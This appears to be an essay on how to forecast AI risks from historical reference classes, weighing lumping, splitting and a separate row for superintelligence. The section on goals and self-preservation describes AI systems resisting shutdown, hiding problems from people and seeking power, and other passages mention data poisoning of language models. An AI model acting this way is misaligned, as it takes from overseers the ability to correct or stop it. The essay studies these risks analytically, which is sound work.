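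Data links AI applications less strongly. Scharre rejects the slogan that data is the new oil, because a barrel of oil will run any engine, whereas better data on Chinese faces doesn't help a system recognise other faces, let alone fly a fighter aircraft. Kerry and Mishra make a similar point about models. They wrote in October 2025 that most systems for driving or medical imaging were specialised, and that progress in language models had not driven their development.

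General-purpose models are taking over work from specialised systems. Developers first train a broad model, often called a foundation model, and then refine it for particular jobs. Kerry and Mishra report that generative tools were quickly absorbing functions such as fraud detection, facial recognition and medical imaging. In the business surveys they cite, the gap between the share of companies using any AI and the share using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. But they argue that the generative model is often just the front end, with specialised systems still doing the work behind it.

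Generative models have also entered fields that Kerry and Mishra offer as evidence of variety, such as robotics and the study of molecules. Baily and colleagues describe models that take in text, images and sensor readings and send a robot instructions, such as how far to turn a joint and with how much force. They also say generative systems can produce chemical structures, computer code, music and mathematical proofs.

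This shows that one family of methods can do many jobs, but not that one model does them all. The system that proposes a chemical structure may differ from the one that writes code. Kerry and Mishra also point to specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and Amazon's DeepFleet, which manages robot traffic. A forecaster who had given robotics, protein research and language models separate rows because different systems do the work would have to reconsider if general-purpose models took over that work.

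The evidence is thinner still for recommender systems and weapons. Kerry and Mishra describe customer-service chatbots that use generative models both to write replies and to personalise them, a job that once needed a separate model. Choosing the next video for YouTube's more than two billion users is a different task, and the model for it has to be very cheap to run. For weapons, Lawfare reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of systems. Scharre points out that armed forces now get AI from commercial companies, unlike stealth technology, which came out of secret defence laboratories. Both facts make it likely that civilian and military systems will share models, but the military could carry out Hegseth's order with one model or many.

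The argument from shared models therefore supports one row for general-purpose models and the tasks they have taken over. It doesn't yet support one row for everything called AI, since a recommender with a purpose-built network shares only methods and chips with a chatbot. A shared model also doesn't guarantee that its abilities will advance together or its failures occur together. Still, the case for treating AI as one technology gets stronger with each task that moves to a general-purpose model.

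### Is the category too elastic?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category, and asks whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to be grouped together. The cotton gin had large economic effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tip pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. Others have applied the term very broadly. David and Wright note that one proposed list includes the factory system and mass production, which are ways of organising work, and that the historian Nathan Rosenberg proposed chemical engineering, an academic discipline. If the category can include all of these, a forecaster learns very little from AI's inclusion in it.

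Bekar and colleagues answer with a stricter test. A general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tip pen. It must also have many uses, start out crude and keep evolving, and work together with technologies that support it, technologies it makes possible, and technologies that transform society. They don't see the cotton gin as a problem, because they never claimed that only general-purpose technologies matter. They accept that some cases will be borderline, as when economists separate monopolies from competitive industries.

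They also defend their level of abstraction. Business schools study what goes on inside a firm, while macroeconomists treat all production as one sector, and both approaches are valid because they answer different questions. This is probably the best general defence of treating AI as one technology, but it works only for some questions, and anyone who relies on it has to say which.

A forecaster should worry more that the members of the class were chosen after their effects were known. Some economists define a general-purpose technology partly by its long-lasting effect on the whole economy, which excludes any technology that had no such effect. Using a class defined this way to predict whether AI will change the economy is like predicting a dachshund's lifespan only from dachshunds that died before twelve.

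Bekar and colleagues avoid the most obvious version of this mistake by leaving economy-wide effects out of the definition. They count lasers as general-purpose because astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, even though lasers fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. But some of their criteria, such as wide use and links to technologies that transform society, are hard to check until a technology has succeeded. They say the computer and the internet surprised people by becoming general-purpose, while hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential but never became efficient enough to spread.

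A fair reference class for AI in 1990 would therefore include fuel cells and every other technology that looked similarly promising at that stage. By 2026 AI has spread much further than fuel cells did, so the objection is weaker now. It still applies to any forecast that assumes AI will transform the economy because electricity did.

It is also easier to add a technology to the general-purpose category than to remove one. Bekar and colleagues argue that research can show that a technology is general-purpose, but that a failed search for the right traits usually cannot show that it isn't, since someone may find them later. This is logically reasonable, but in practice it means the list of general-purpose technologies will keep growing, and David and Wright already thought it was too long in 1999.

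### Breadth and destruction

Classing technologies by breadth of use reveals little about how much damage they can do. The sixteen technologies that Baily and colleagues list include writing, the waterwheel and the internal combustion engine. The list omits nuclear weapons, so a forecaster who takes precedents only from it will not consider them. Hötte and colleagues give nuclear power as an example of an important technology that is too specialised to belong to the class.

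Those who treat AI as one technology reply that broad technologies become destructive through what they make possible. Scharre points out that industrialisation produced machine guns, railways, submarines and military aircraft, which made the two world wars far more destructive. He expects AI to do for the mental side of war what industry did for the physical side. In an interview with Rodriguez in October 2025, he described a "battlefield singularity", the point when war moves too fast for people to keep up.

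This reply would change the scores in a table of attributes. The small table earlier gave electricity only 2 out of 10 for destructive ceiling, which counts the harm it does directly. But the first atomic bombs needed uranium and plutonium from plants that ran on enormous amounts of electric power. If electricity gets a 10 for helping to make them possible, it becomes the nearest neighbour of superintelligence, at a distance of 9.00 against 9.11 for engineered pathogens. The forecaster would then have to credit the other technologies with everything they made possible too, and most of the broad ones would end up near the top of the scale, with scores too similar to distinguish them.

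Scharre's history also poses a problem for those who treat AI as one technology. The deaths came from machine guns and aircraft, which had their own designs, owners and rules of use. Studying those weapons would have been more useful for predicting the number of deaths than studying "industrialisation".

The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that arms inspectors could count and cap, because AI is a general capability. This is a sensible argument about treaties, since nobody can count AI systems the way they count warheads. But someone forecasting a catastrophe needs to know whether AI could do as much damage as warheads, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

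A better reply is to keep AI in one row of the forecaster's table and add columns that describe it more fully. Dafoe (2022) considers AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, and each view draws attention to different effects. With these as extra columns, AI could score high on both breadth and danger. But forecasters who do this can no longer simply use general-purpose technologies as their reference class, because the past technology closest to AI in breadth may be nothing like it in the other columns.

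## The case for treating AI as many technologies

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say we talk about AI much as people would talk about transport if their only word for cars, bikes, trucks and spacecraft were "vehicle". People in that world argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When engineers build a better rocket, journalists report that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask their car dealers when the new models will arrive.

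The customers made a forecasting mistake when they took progress in one kind of vehicle as evidence about another because both had the same name. Accident rates can mislead in the same way. The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost its crew on two of them, or about one in 68. Eight of the 38.7 million airline flights in 2025 ended in a fatal accident, or about one in 4.8 million. Counting them all together as "flights" gives a rate of about one in 3.9 million, which is close to the risk for an airline passenger but understates the risk for an astronaut by a factor of more than 50,000.

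Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is that a chatbot and the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. Chatbot users can often check the answers they get, while people affected by a prediction may never have chosen the software that made it. In one case, an American health insurer's program estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. The insurer stopped paying at that point, although she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help.

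In 2024 they found generative AI immature and unreliable but were cautiously optimistic about it in the long run. They were much more pessimistic about software that predicts what will happen to a particular person, because many of its problems would remain even if the software improved. Three defendants with the same age and criminal record get the same risk score, even if one is remorseful, another is innocent and the third is planning another crime. A larger model wouldn't fix this, because those differences aren't in the data. So rapid progress in chatbots is weak evidence that predictions about people will improve.

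### Bender and Suchman on the label

Narayanan and Kapoor accept "AI" as an umbrella term for loosely related technologies. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it for the proposal that funded the Dartmouth workshop. He and his three co-authors needed a name that would unite problems as different as programming languages and neural networks, and distinguish their project from Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics. The term now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, recommend products, match faces and produce text. Bender describes these as separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even if some share components.

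The papers Bender cites as examples also come from very different times. The speech recognition paper is from 1952, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, the recommender systems paper is from 1992, and the large language model paper is from 2020. During the "AI winters", when funders lost interest in AI as a whole, researchers kept working on practical problems such as speech and translation, often without calling their work AI. This suggests that the different kinds of AI have their own histories, and that a single start date for "AI" would be wrong for most of them.

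But the winters are also evidence for treating AI as one technology. According to Bender, the first American winter followed a critical 1966 report on machine translation. If disappointment with one kind of AI can reduce funding for others, their histories are not fully separate.

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, is more concerned with who benefits from the label. People who disagree about nearly everything else about AI still agree that it is a thing, and she argues that this makes further investment easier. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, she calls this a "strategic vagueness", in which people who aren't sure what the word refers to assume that somebody else knows. She wants researchers to study particular techniques, where people use them and what effects they have.

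The name "AI" can help promoters, which is a good reason to be suspicious when a company compares its product with electricity. But it is a weak reason to split AI into many technologies, because a name that helps promoters can still refer to a real group. Splitting can also serve commercial interests, since a company that sells loan software would presumably prefer that regulators not group its product with autonomous weapons.

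If Suchman is right about investment, a forecaster who wants to predict it should probably treat AI as one case. Companies that investors fund because of a shared label are likely to gain and lose funding together, even if their products have nothing in common. Bender reports that AI companies received 64% of the money invested in American startups in the first half of 2025, and argues that salespeople use the impression chatbots make to sell quite different products.

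In another passage that Downes quotes, Suchman says the label "AI" refers to the dominant techniques for extracting statistical patterns from large datasets by adjusting parameters in response to feedback. Someone who treats AI as one technology could use that definition unchanged.

### Military AI

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, make the most detailed case for splitting. They look only at the armed forces and still find systems with little in common. Their survey covers four broad uses:

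| Use | Example | A worry about this kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Lavender, which reportedly ranks people as possible targets for the Israeli army | Officers let a score decide whom to kill |
| Weapons | Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile | The missile hits the wrong target |
| Operational support | PANDA, which helps the US Air Force plan maintenance | Aircraft that crashed are missing from the data |
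| Administration | iFinder, which searches and summarises documents for the German armed forces | The chatbot makes something up |

A serious criticism of one system often does not apply to another. Face recognition from the company Clearview AI may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. That objection hardly applies to Primer's software, which transcribes and translates intercepted Russian speech, though it might mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. The worry that people will leave a decision about killing to a machine is strongest for systems like Lavender. For a missile that picks its final target within limits an operator has set, Wood and colleagues think the main question is its reliability. They list no ethical or legal problems for predictive maintenance.

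Wood and colleagues' survey is useful to forecasters, though it contains no forecasts. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes mines and some anti-radar missiles. The small table earlier listed land mines as the nearest neighbour of autonomous weapons, but under this definition they are autonomous weapons, so a forecaster has decades of evidence to start from. Decision-support systems have been in use since the 1970s. Someone looking for precedents for "AI" could easily miss both mines and these systems. The older record may still understate the risk, since Wood and colleagues expect AI to make longer and more open-ended missions possible.

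Their survey also contains evidence against splitting. Its closing table lists technical challenges for eleven categories and subcategories of military AI. All eleven include reliability or robustness, and seven include biased data. The ethical and legal problems vary much more. Military AI systems often seem to go wrong in similar ways, with consequences that seem to depend on what they are used for.

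*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) uses the similarities to propose one rule for several kinds of system. A system would get extra oversight if it contributed to decisions or advice about lethal force and depended on machine learning in a way that brings particular risks, such as performing badly in conditions unlike its training data. A model that only advises a commander could therefore come under the same rule as a weapon. For a forecaster, evidence about how learned systems cope with unfamiliar conditions may then transfer between the advisory model and the weapon, even if evidence about the number of deaths does not.

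### What a map of 20,000 tasks can show

Kerry and Mishra tried to show the variety of AI with leaderboards from Papers with Code, a website that recorded how models performed on published tests. The leaderboards they collected cover more than 20,000 tasks, with most of the coverage after 2015. The tasks range from predicting the properties of molecules to sharpening video. Kerry and Mishra sorted them into domains and subdomains, then mapped how much research each had attracted.

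The map shows that researchers work on many problems and that language is only part of the field. It can't show how many technologies solve those problems, because it counts tests, and the same model can be run on many tests. Similarly, a long catalogue of electrical appliances wouldn't show that electricity is thousands of technologies. The map also depends on what researchers choose to publish, so it probably includes little about weapons.

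A forecaster would learn more from how scores change over time than from the number of tasks. If performance in driving, translation and protein research tended to improve at the same times, combining them in one row for AI would lose little information. A task that stalled for years while the others improved would need its own row.

Kerry and Mishra use an analogy with evolution to argue that AI's abilities should develop separately. Vision goes back more than 500 million years, while language is perhaps 50,000 to 200,000 years old. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divided human intelligence into eight kinds. But people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that human abilities are less separate than Gardner's list implies. Neither analogy can settle whether AI's abilities improve together, which has to be measured.

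### From policy to forecasting

Most of these writers want better laws or a clearer public debate. To turn their case into one about forecasting, we need an argument like this:

1. The systems called AI differ in what makes them succeed or fail.
2. A past technology is a good guide to an AI system only if similar causes were at work.
3. So a past technology that is a good guide to one kind of AI may be a bad guide to another.

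The evidence for the first premise is strong, but the second is too strict. A life insurer can forecast how many customers will die without a separate table for every disease, because different causes can produce similar death rates. A regulator, however, needs to know the cause to write a rule that removes it. Differences between AI systems therefore matter more for regulation than for forecasting, where they matter only if they change the likelihood, speed or size of the outcome.

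Bender, Suchman, and Wood and colleagues apply their arguments to policy but not to forecasting. Kerry and Mishra come closer to forecasting when they compare the spread of ChatGPT, rather than of AI in general, with that of Instagram, Facebook and the iPhone. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in a few months, faster than any of them. But Kerry and Mishra use the comparison to explain why language models get so much attention, not to predict how other kinds of AI will spread.

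Narayanan and Kapoor make separate predictions for generative and predictive AI, but they reason from how each works and where it has failed, not from past technologies. Their approach could also include historical cases. For example, credit scores, which lenders have used for decades, would be a sensible comparison for software that predicts how people will behave, but a poor one for chatbots.

### One model in several rows

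Bender's statement that all AI systems are purpose-built is hard to reconcile with general-purpose models, since the same language model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a report. Bender distinguishes between a method that researchers can use to train many systems, each for a different task, and the more ambitious goal of a machine that learns as flexibly as people do. A general-purpose model fits neither description, because it can do many tasks but need not learn as people do.

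Bender could reply that a language model has a single purpose, producing likely text, since letters, programs and reports are all text. This may be true, but a purpose that broad gives a forecaster no reason to treat translation and programming as separate technologies.

A better reply is that the risk depends on the job even when the model is the same. Wood and colleagues compare two systems that use language models to handle official documents. The US defence department's GAMECHANGER uses its model mainly to find policies, so it avoids many of the problems that arise when a model writes text. The German iFinder also generates text, and Wood and colleagues reject its maker's assurance that it cannot invent things. By this reasoning, forecasters should divide AI by use rather than by model.

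Splitting AI by use does not make the cases independent, though. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 pieces of poisoned data compromised a language model. If ten products run on the compromised model, all ten could have the same flaw. The products may belong in separate rows because they do different jobs, but they aren't independent evidence of how often models fail.

Kerry and Mishra's report that generative tools are taking over specialised work also counts against splitting. They reply that the generative model is often only a front end. A forecaster can test this by removing the specialised system and measuring how much worse the results get. If they hardly change, the forecaster should treat the two systems as one technology. Kerry and Mishra also note, in favour of splitting, that companies such as Alibaba are releasing separate models for code, mathematics and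 speech. But developers can make specialised models by refining a broad one, so separate models aren't necessarily separate technologies.

### Umbrella terms in law

In a preprint from February 2026, Wood and colleagues wrote that "at no point" should people discuss, criticise or try to regulate AI as such. In the milder version published in May, they accept that law may need an umbrella term to set its scope, but ask people to drop the term once they turn to a particular system or problem.

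This concession does little to weaken the case for treating AI as many technologies, because the scope of a law determines who has to obey it and doesn't imply that everything it covers is alike. Traffic law can apply to all vehicles and still set different speed limits for cars and trucks. The umbrella term is also the right unit for some forecasts, such as how many companies regulators will fine under the European Union's AI Act, but it doesn't follow that everything the Act covers will spread at the same speed.

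### Where to stop splitting

If different causes and failures justify separate rows, it is hard to see where to stop splitting. Chatbots from two companies differ, as do two versions of the same chatbot, and the same version is used differently in a hospital and in a bank. Wood and colleagues don't claim to have a complete classification, and say that the context of use usually matters more than the system itself. They suggest that writers on policy specify a system's design, its abilities, the step of work it performs and how people control it. Just four options for each would make 256 kinds of AI, most of them without a matching past technology.

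The best reply is that a forecaster should stop when further splitting would make the forecast worse. A simple case shows where that happens. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long two kinds of AI will take to reach wide use, and has n past technologies that resemble each kind. The times within each group vary with a standard deviation of σ years, and the true averages of the two groups differ by D years. If the forecaster estimates a group's average from its own n cases, the expected squared error is

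σ² / n

If the forecaster combines the groups and uses all 2n cases, the expected squared error is

D² / 4 + σ² / 2n

The second term is smaller than before because there is twice as much data. The first is the price of lumping, since the combined average lies halfway between the two true ones. Splitting gives the smaller error when

D > σ √(2/n)

If σ is 15 years and there are only two past cases per group, splitting helps only if the groups' true averages differ by more than 15 years. This threshold falls to 7.5 years with eight cases per group and to 3 years with fifty. Each split leaves fewer cases per group, which makes the next split harder to justify. Dividing a group of eight into two groups of four raises the threshold from 7.5 to 10.6 years.

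This sets a point at which to stop splitting, although that point depends on the question. Nobody knows D, and an estimate from a handful of past technologies would be very rough, so the arguments about causes are useful here. Wood and colleagues give good reasons to expect maintenance software and weapons to differ greatly in how many people they might kill, but much weaker reasons to expect them to differ greatly in how often they meet conditions they weren't trained for.

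### Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI as a whole with earlier technologies in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes their statement that electricity and the internet are "normal" in their sense. Prospect magazine says the pair carefully separate the tasks AI is good at from those it will probably stay bad at, then reports Narayanan's view that AI will be as transformative as electricity or the internet. They seem to be making a forecast about AI as a single category, even though they warn against grouping different technologies under one word, such as "vehicle".

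One defence of "AI as Normal Technology" is that it uses "normal" only to reject more extreme claims. A review on the legal site Jotwell interprets the word as a contrast with what believers in human-level AI expect. That explains the title, but a forecaster who uses electricity to predict how fast AI will spread still needs a reason to think the comparison holds for both chatbots and loan software.

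In a May 2026 post in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they have separate arguments about jobs and about misuse. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because companies have to develop products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Those delays come mostly from the organisations that adopt a technology, so they could slow down very different kinds of AI, much as they slowed down the electric motor. Treating AI as one technology is therefore reasonable when forecasting its effect on jobs.

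The argument doesn't carry over to misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. They ask instead whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They also consider nuclear weapons as a precedent, but reject the comparison because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. So they already change the historical comparison to suit the question.

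Kapoor and Narayanan are less careful about changing the unit of analysis when they write about misuse. By "AI" they mostly mean the most advanced general-purpose models. Their post mainly discusses attacks on computer systems and the misuse of biology, and the abilities that worry people in those areas belong to these models, not to loan software.

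## The case for coding superintelligence separately

A forecaster who splits AI by use puts chatbots, loan software and weapons in separate rows, but still compares each with past technologies. Some writers think that existing AI resembles tools such as the steam engine, but that a superintelligence would belong with agents, which pursue their own goals, such as new species, states and corporations.

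The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this in *Superintelligence* (2014). Humans dominate other animals because of their brains, not their muscles or claws, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom argues that if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. He adds that humans, unlike the gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move.

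Under the gorilla argument, each row of the forecaster's table becomes an occasion when a more capable agent appeared among less capable ones, and the outcome column records what happened to those already there. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected such figures for species and for governments and corporations, which he considers in some sense superintelligent compared with individuals. He also collected figures for past inventions. He thought superhuman AI fitted most obviously among inventions, but he gave the most weight to species because he found them more informative.

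The comparison with species also has weaknesses. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Humans may therefore be the exception among intelligent species, and the choice of unit matters again, because Freitas-Groff's extinction rates fall by a factor of 450 when he averages over all primate species instead of using humans alone. Species also drive others extinct through disease and hunting, which may have little to do with AI. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all ways of using an ecosystem without regard for the other species in it, which a superintelligence could do too. States and corporations are a looser match, since it is hard to say which resources belong to the organisation and which to its members.

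### Goals, self-preservation and resistance

Carlsmith defines an AI agent more precisely, as a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. He adds a second property, strategic awareness, which means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. A system with both properties could work out that it will not reach its objective if somebody turns it off. It would then have a reason to prevent that, whatever the objective was.

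*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, makes the same point with a system that manages a supply chain. The system can acquire resources and keep its options open without any desire for power, because both are good ways to run a supply chain. The survey also describes an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. They scored points only for hiding or finding each other, but they learned to take control of objects in the playing area because it helped them win.

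These properties could make accidents harder to correct. Carlsmith argues that a system without power-seeking aims can do harm only with the power it already has, and will not try to keep that power when people step in. People therefore have a good chance of noticing and correcting the problem before it becomes a catastrophe. A superintelligence might hide the problem or adapt to each countermeasure. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, no other technology actively resists attempts to limit its effects.

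Technologies themselves have generally not resisted control, but their owners often have. A state with nuclear weapons, for example, may do a great deal to prevent disarmament. The historical record therefore includes some intelligent resistance, but only by people roughly as capable as the people they resist. Germs also adapt to drugs without any intelligence. Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy to AI than most technologies are, but says they lack the relevant kind of agency.

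The distinction between tools and agents also differs from the distinction between existing AI and superintelligence. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as an agent that plans, although it models only the game. He also thinks much of an automated economy might run on systems that do not plan in this way, because jobs such as translation do not seem to require it. So if agency is the reason for a separate row, the row should be for systems that plan with strategic awareness, however intelligent they are.

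### Beyond the edge of the data

A separate row also has a statistical justification, which does not depend on whether a superintelligence would have goals. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng consider a model of how inflation affects a US president's approval rating. The available data support an estimate for a rise in inflation of 2 percentage points. The model will also produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points, but that estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of curve the analyst chose.

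King and Zeng prove that this problem grows with distance. Suppose two models, g₁ and g₂, give about the same answer at x*, the centre of the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At any other point x, the most they can disagree by is approximately

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|

The two models may still agree far from the data, but the data don't guarantee it. Suppose that technologies scoring 1, 2 and 3 on some attribute had worst accidents that killed 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people. A straight line comes within 350 deaths of all three, and so does a rule that deaths double with each additional point of score. For a technology that scores 10, the line predicts about 14,000 deaths and the doubling rule predicts 512,000. A confidence interval around either prediction would be misleadingly narrow, because it assumes that the model behind it is correct.

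In the small table, superintelligence is far even from its nearest neighbour, and including it changes the nearest neighbour of AI as a whole. That is a good reason not to average it with existing systems, but it doesn't make the estimate from its separate row trustworthy. King and Zeng say that choosing a model more carefully won't help with such a case, and that the analyst needs better data, better theory or a different question. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), they found that many scholars of democracy and of United Nations peacebuilding had unknowingly relied more on their models than on their data. Those scholars were studying real countries, which are much closer to the historical record than a superintelligence is.

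Defenders of the species comparison could reply that it supplies better data. If cases are scored by how far a newcomer's intelligence exceeds that of everyone already there, early humans may have scored nearly as high as a superintelligence would, so the forecaster can extrapolate less. But humans are the only case near that end of the scale, so the forecast would rest on one closer case instead of a set of more distant ones.

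### Scoring something that does not exist

A coder can score land mines by studying them, but there is no superintelligence to study, so the coder has to score a description of one. The 10 for independence from an operator comes from that description. Another coder could just as reasonably describe a superintelligence that acts only on request and give it a 3. The two coders would be scoring different scenarios, so their scores could differ without any disagreement about facts.

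Any rate that comes from such a row is conditional on its scenario. To get the probability of a catastrophe caused by the system, the forecaster has to multiply the rate by the probability that the scenario happens. Carlsmith put the chance that people will be able to build advanced, strategically aware planners, at an affordable cost, by 2070 at about 65%. If similar past cases suggested a 10% chance of catastrophe from such systems (a figure invented for this example), the result would be

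0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065, or 6.5%

Both numbers must refer to the same scenario. Carlsmith's 65% is the chance that such systems become feasible, whether or not anyone builds them. These systems only have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, so 65% would be too high for a superintelligence that outperforms people in nearly every field. Catastrophes caused by existing kinds of AI are left out, and the forecaster has to add them from the rows for those kinds.

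The scenario's definition also must not include the outcome being forecast. Some writers define advanced AI as AI that transforms the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Carlsmith avoids that definition because he wants to forecast the transformation. A coder who scores superintelligence 10 for destructive ceiling because it might wipe out humanity comes close to the same mistake, since the score then assumes part of the forecast's conclusion.

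### Reference class tennis

If superintelligence does not belong with past technologies, the forecaster has to choose among many other reference classes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that picking one out of a hundred for a forecast decades ahead amounts to assuming the conclusion. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own.

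In his example, three people put the intelligence explosion in different reference classes. One commenter grouped the belief in a coming explosion with religious and political beliefs in a new world, good or evil, none of which had come true by the commenter's count. The economist Robin Hanson compared the explosion itself with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth, and concluded that the next period might have a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, which suggest that expecting things to continue as before would be a serious mistake. Whichever of the three turns out to be right, its supporters will be able to say afterwards that their class was the obvious choice.

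Yudkowsky accepts reference classes when the new case comes "from the same barrel" as the old ones. For example, students who expect to finish an essay ten days early, but have usually finished one day early, will probably finish one day early again, because there are many past cases and the new one is as similar to them as they are to each other. He thinks self-improving AI differs too much from farming to be forecast this way.

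Hanson had already answered a version of this objection in the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He argued that an analyst can fit a statistical model to any set of cases, described in any way, and that people reason so badly so often about the details of a particular case that even a crude comparison usually does better. Simple linear models, for example, often beat expert intuition. But King and Zeng's proof limits how much this shows about superintelligence, because a linear model that beats experts on cases near its data has not been tested on cases far from it.

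Freitas-Groff replies more modestly that some reference classes are more plausible than others, even if none is clearly correct. A collection of them also shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For instance, the estimate of extinction risk rises as people give more weight to what humans did to other animals. Two people who disagree about the probability can then see that they disagree about whether a superintelligence would be like a new species, and argue about that instead.

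This answers the objection that reference classes cut off debate, but it doesn't show how to get a probability from the collection. An average across the classes depends on how many classes someone thought of and how finely they divided them, which is the duplicate problem again. Freitas-Groff gives overlapping classes less weight, but relies on his own judgment of how much they overlap.

### Is there any usable class for extinction?

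Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say no reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI, then add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". Their scale starts with coin tosses, followed by car insurance, where changing the reference class might change the estimated risk by 20%. Political events are further along, and extinction by AI is far beyond them. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and conclude that we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

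Freitas-Groff's own estimates vary widely with how he uses reference classes. They put the chance of extinction by 2070 anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six, a range of more than a thousandfold.

Part of their argument applies only to policy. They think a government needs to justify a burdensome rule with evidence that reasonable people can accept, but they don't object to such forecasts as academic work. A company or a researcher can act on a much weaker estimate. The lack of a base rate also doesn't mean the risk is small.

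They compare this risk with that of an asteroid strike. Nobody has observed a strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and a physical theory linking the size of impacts to their frequency justifies extrapolating far beyond those records. A similar theory linking accidents with today's AI to the loss of control over a superintelligence would help, but none exists.

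A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing among other things that probabilities let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a strong argument for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, but a weaker one for forecasts of extinction, because a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this flaw.

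### Where present models end

To code superintelligence in a separate row, a forecaster must be able to tell where existing AI ends and superintelligence begins. That would be easy if superintelligence arrived as a new invention, but much harder if language models gradually developed into it. Carlsmith himself says that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

The best place to look for such a development is AI research, since models that improve AI could speed up the development of their own successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended research problems, each model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times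 as efficiently as the best expert attempt. The corresponding figure for GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03.

On one reading, the transition is already under way. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and it passed the human level without any obvious change in the kind of system. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that the research skills they did not measure are improving just as fast.

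The same experiment also supports a more cautious reading. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final results and ignored computing time, they found no acceleration, with scores doubling every 14.6 months throughout. At that rate, scores less than double in a year, whereas the earlier trend implies a sixteenfold increase. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human submissions did either, which makes the finding less damaging to the models.

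A bigger gap is that *TasteVal* gave the models their problems. Other tests from 2026 suggest that models are weaker at judging what is worth doing:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.
- Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave models the records of real biology projects and asked for the next step. Opus 5.5 met about 40% of the criteria, which came from what the laboratory had actually decided.
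- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Both readings fit a system that is better than experts at some parts of research and worse at others. The superintelligence row stays hypothetical until AI is far better than experts in nearly every field, but a model could take over most AI research, or become dangerous, well before then. A forecast with one row for language models and one for superintelligence has no row that fits such a model.

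Suppose a language model's scores in the small table move in a straight line from 9, 4 and 5 to superintelligence's 10, 10 and 10. The internet is the nearest neighbour for the first 45% of the way, industrial chemistry is nearest from there to 82%, and engineered pathogens are nearest after that. A forecaster who scored only the two endpoints would miss the comparison with chemistry. Real progress would be less even, and every stage beyond today's models is a scenario that needs its own probability.

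## The case for pooling in part instead of choosing

Under lumping, splitting or a separate row for superintelligence, a forecaster has to decide whether a past case counts fully or not at all. Statisticians who study many related groups often avoid that decision by estimating each group from its own cases, then moving the estimate part of the way toward the average of all the groups.

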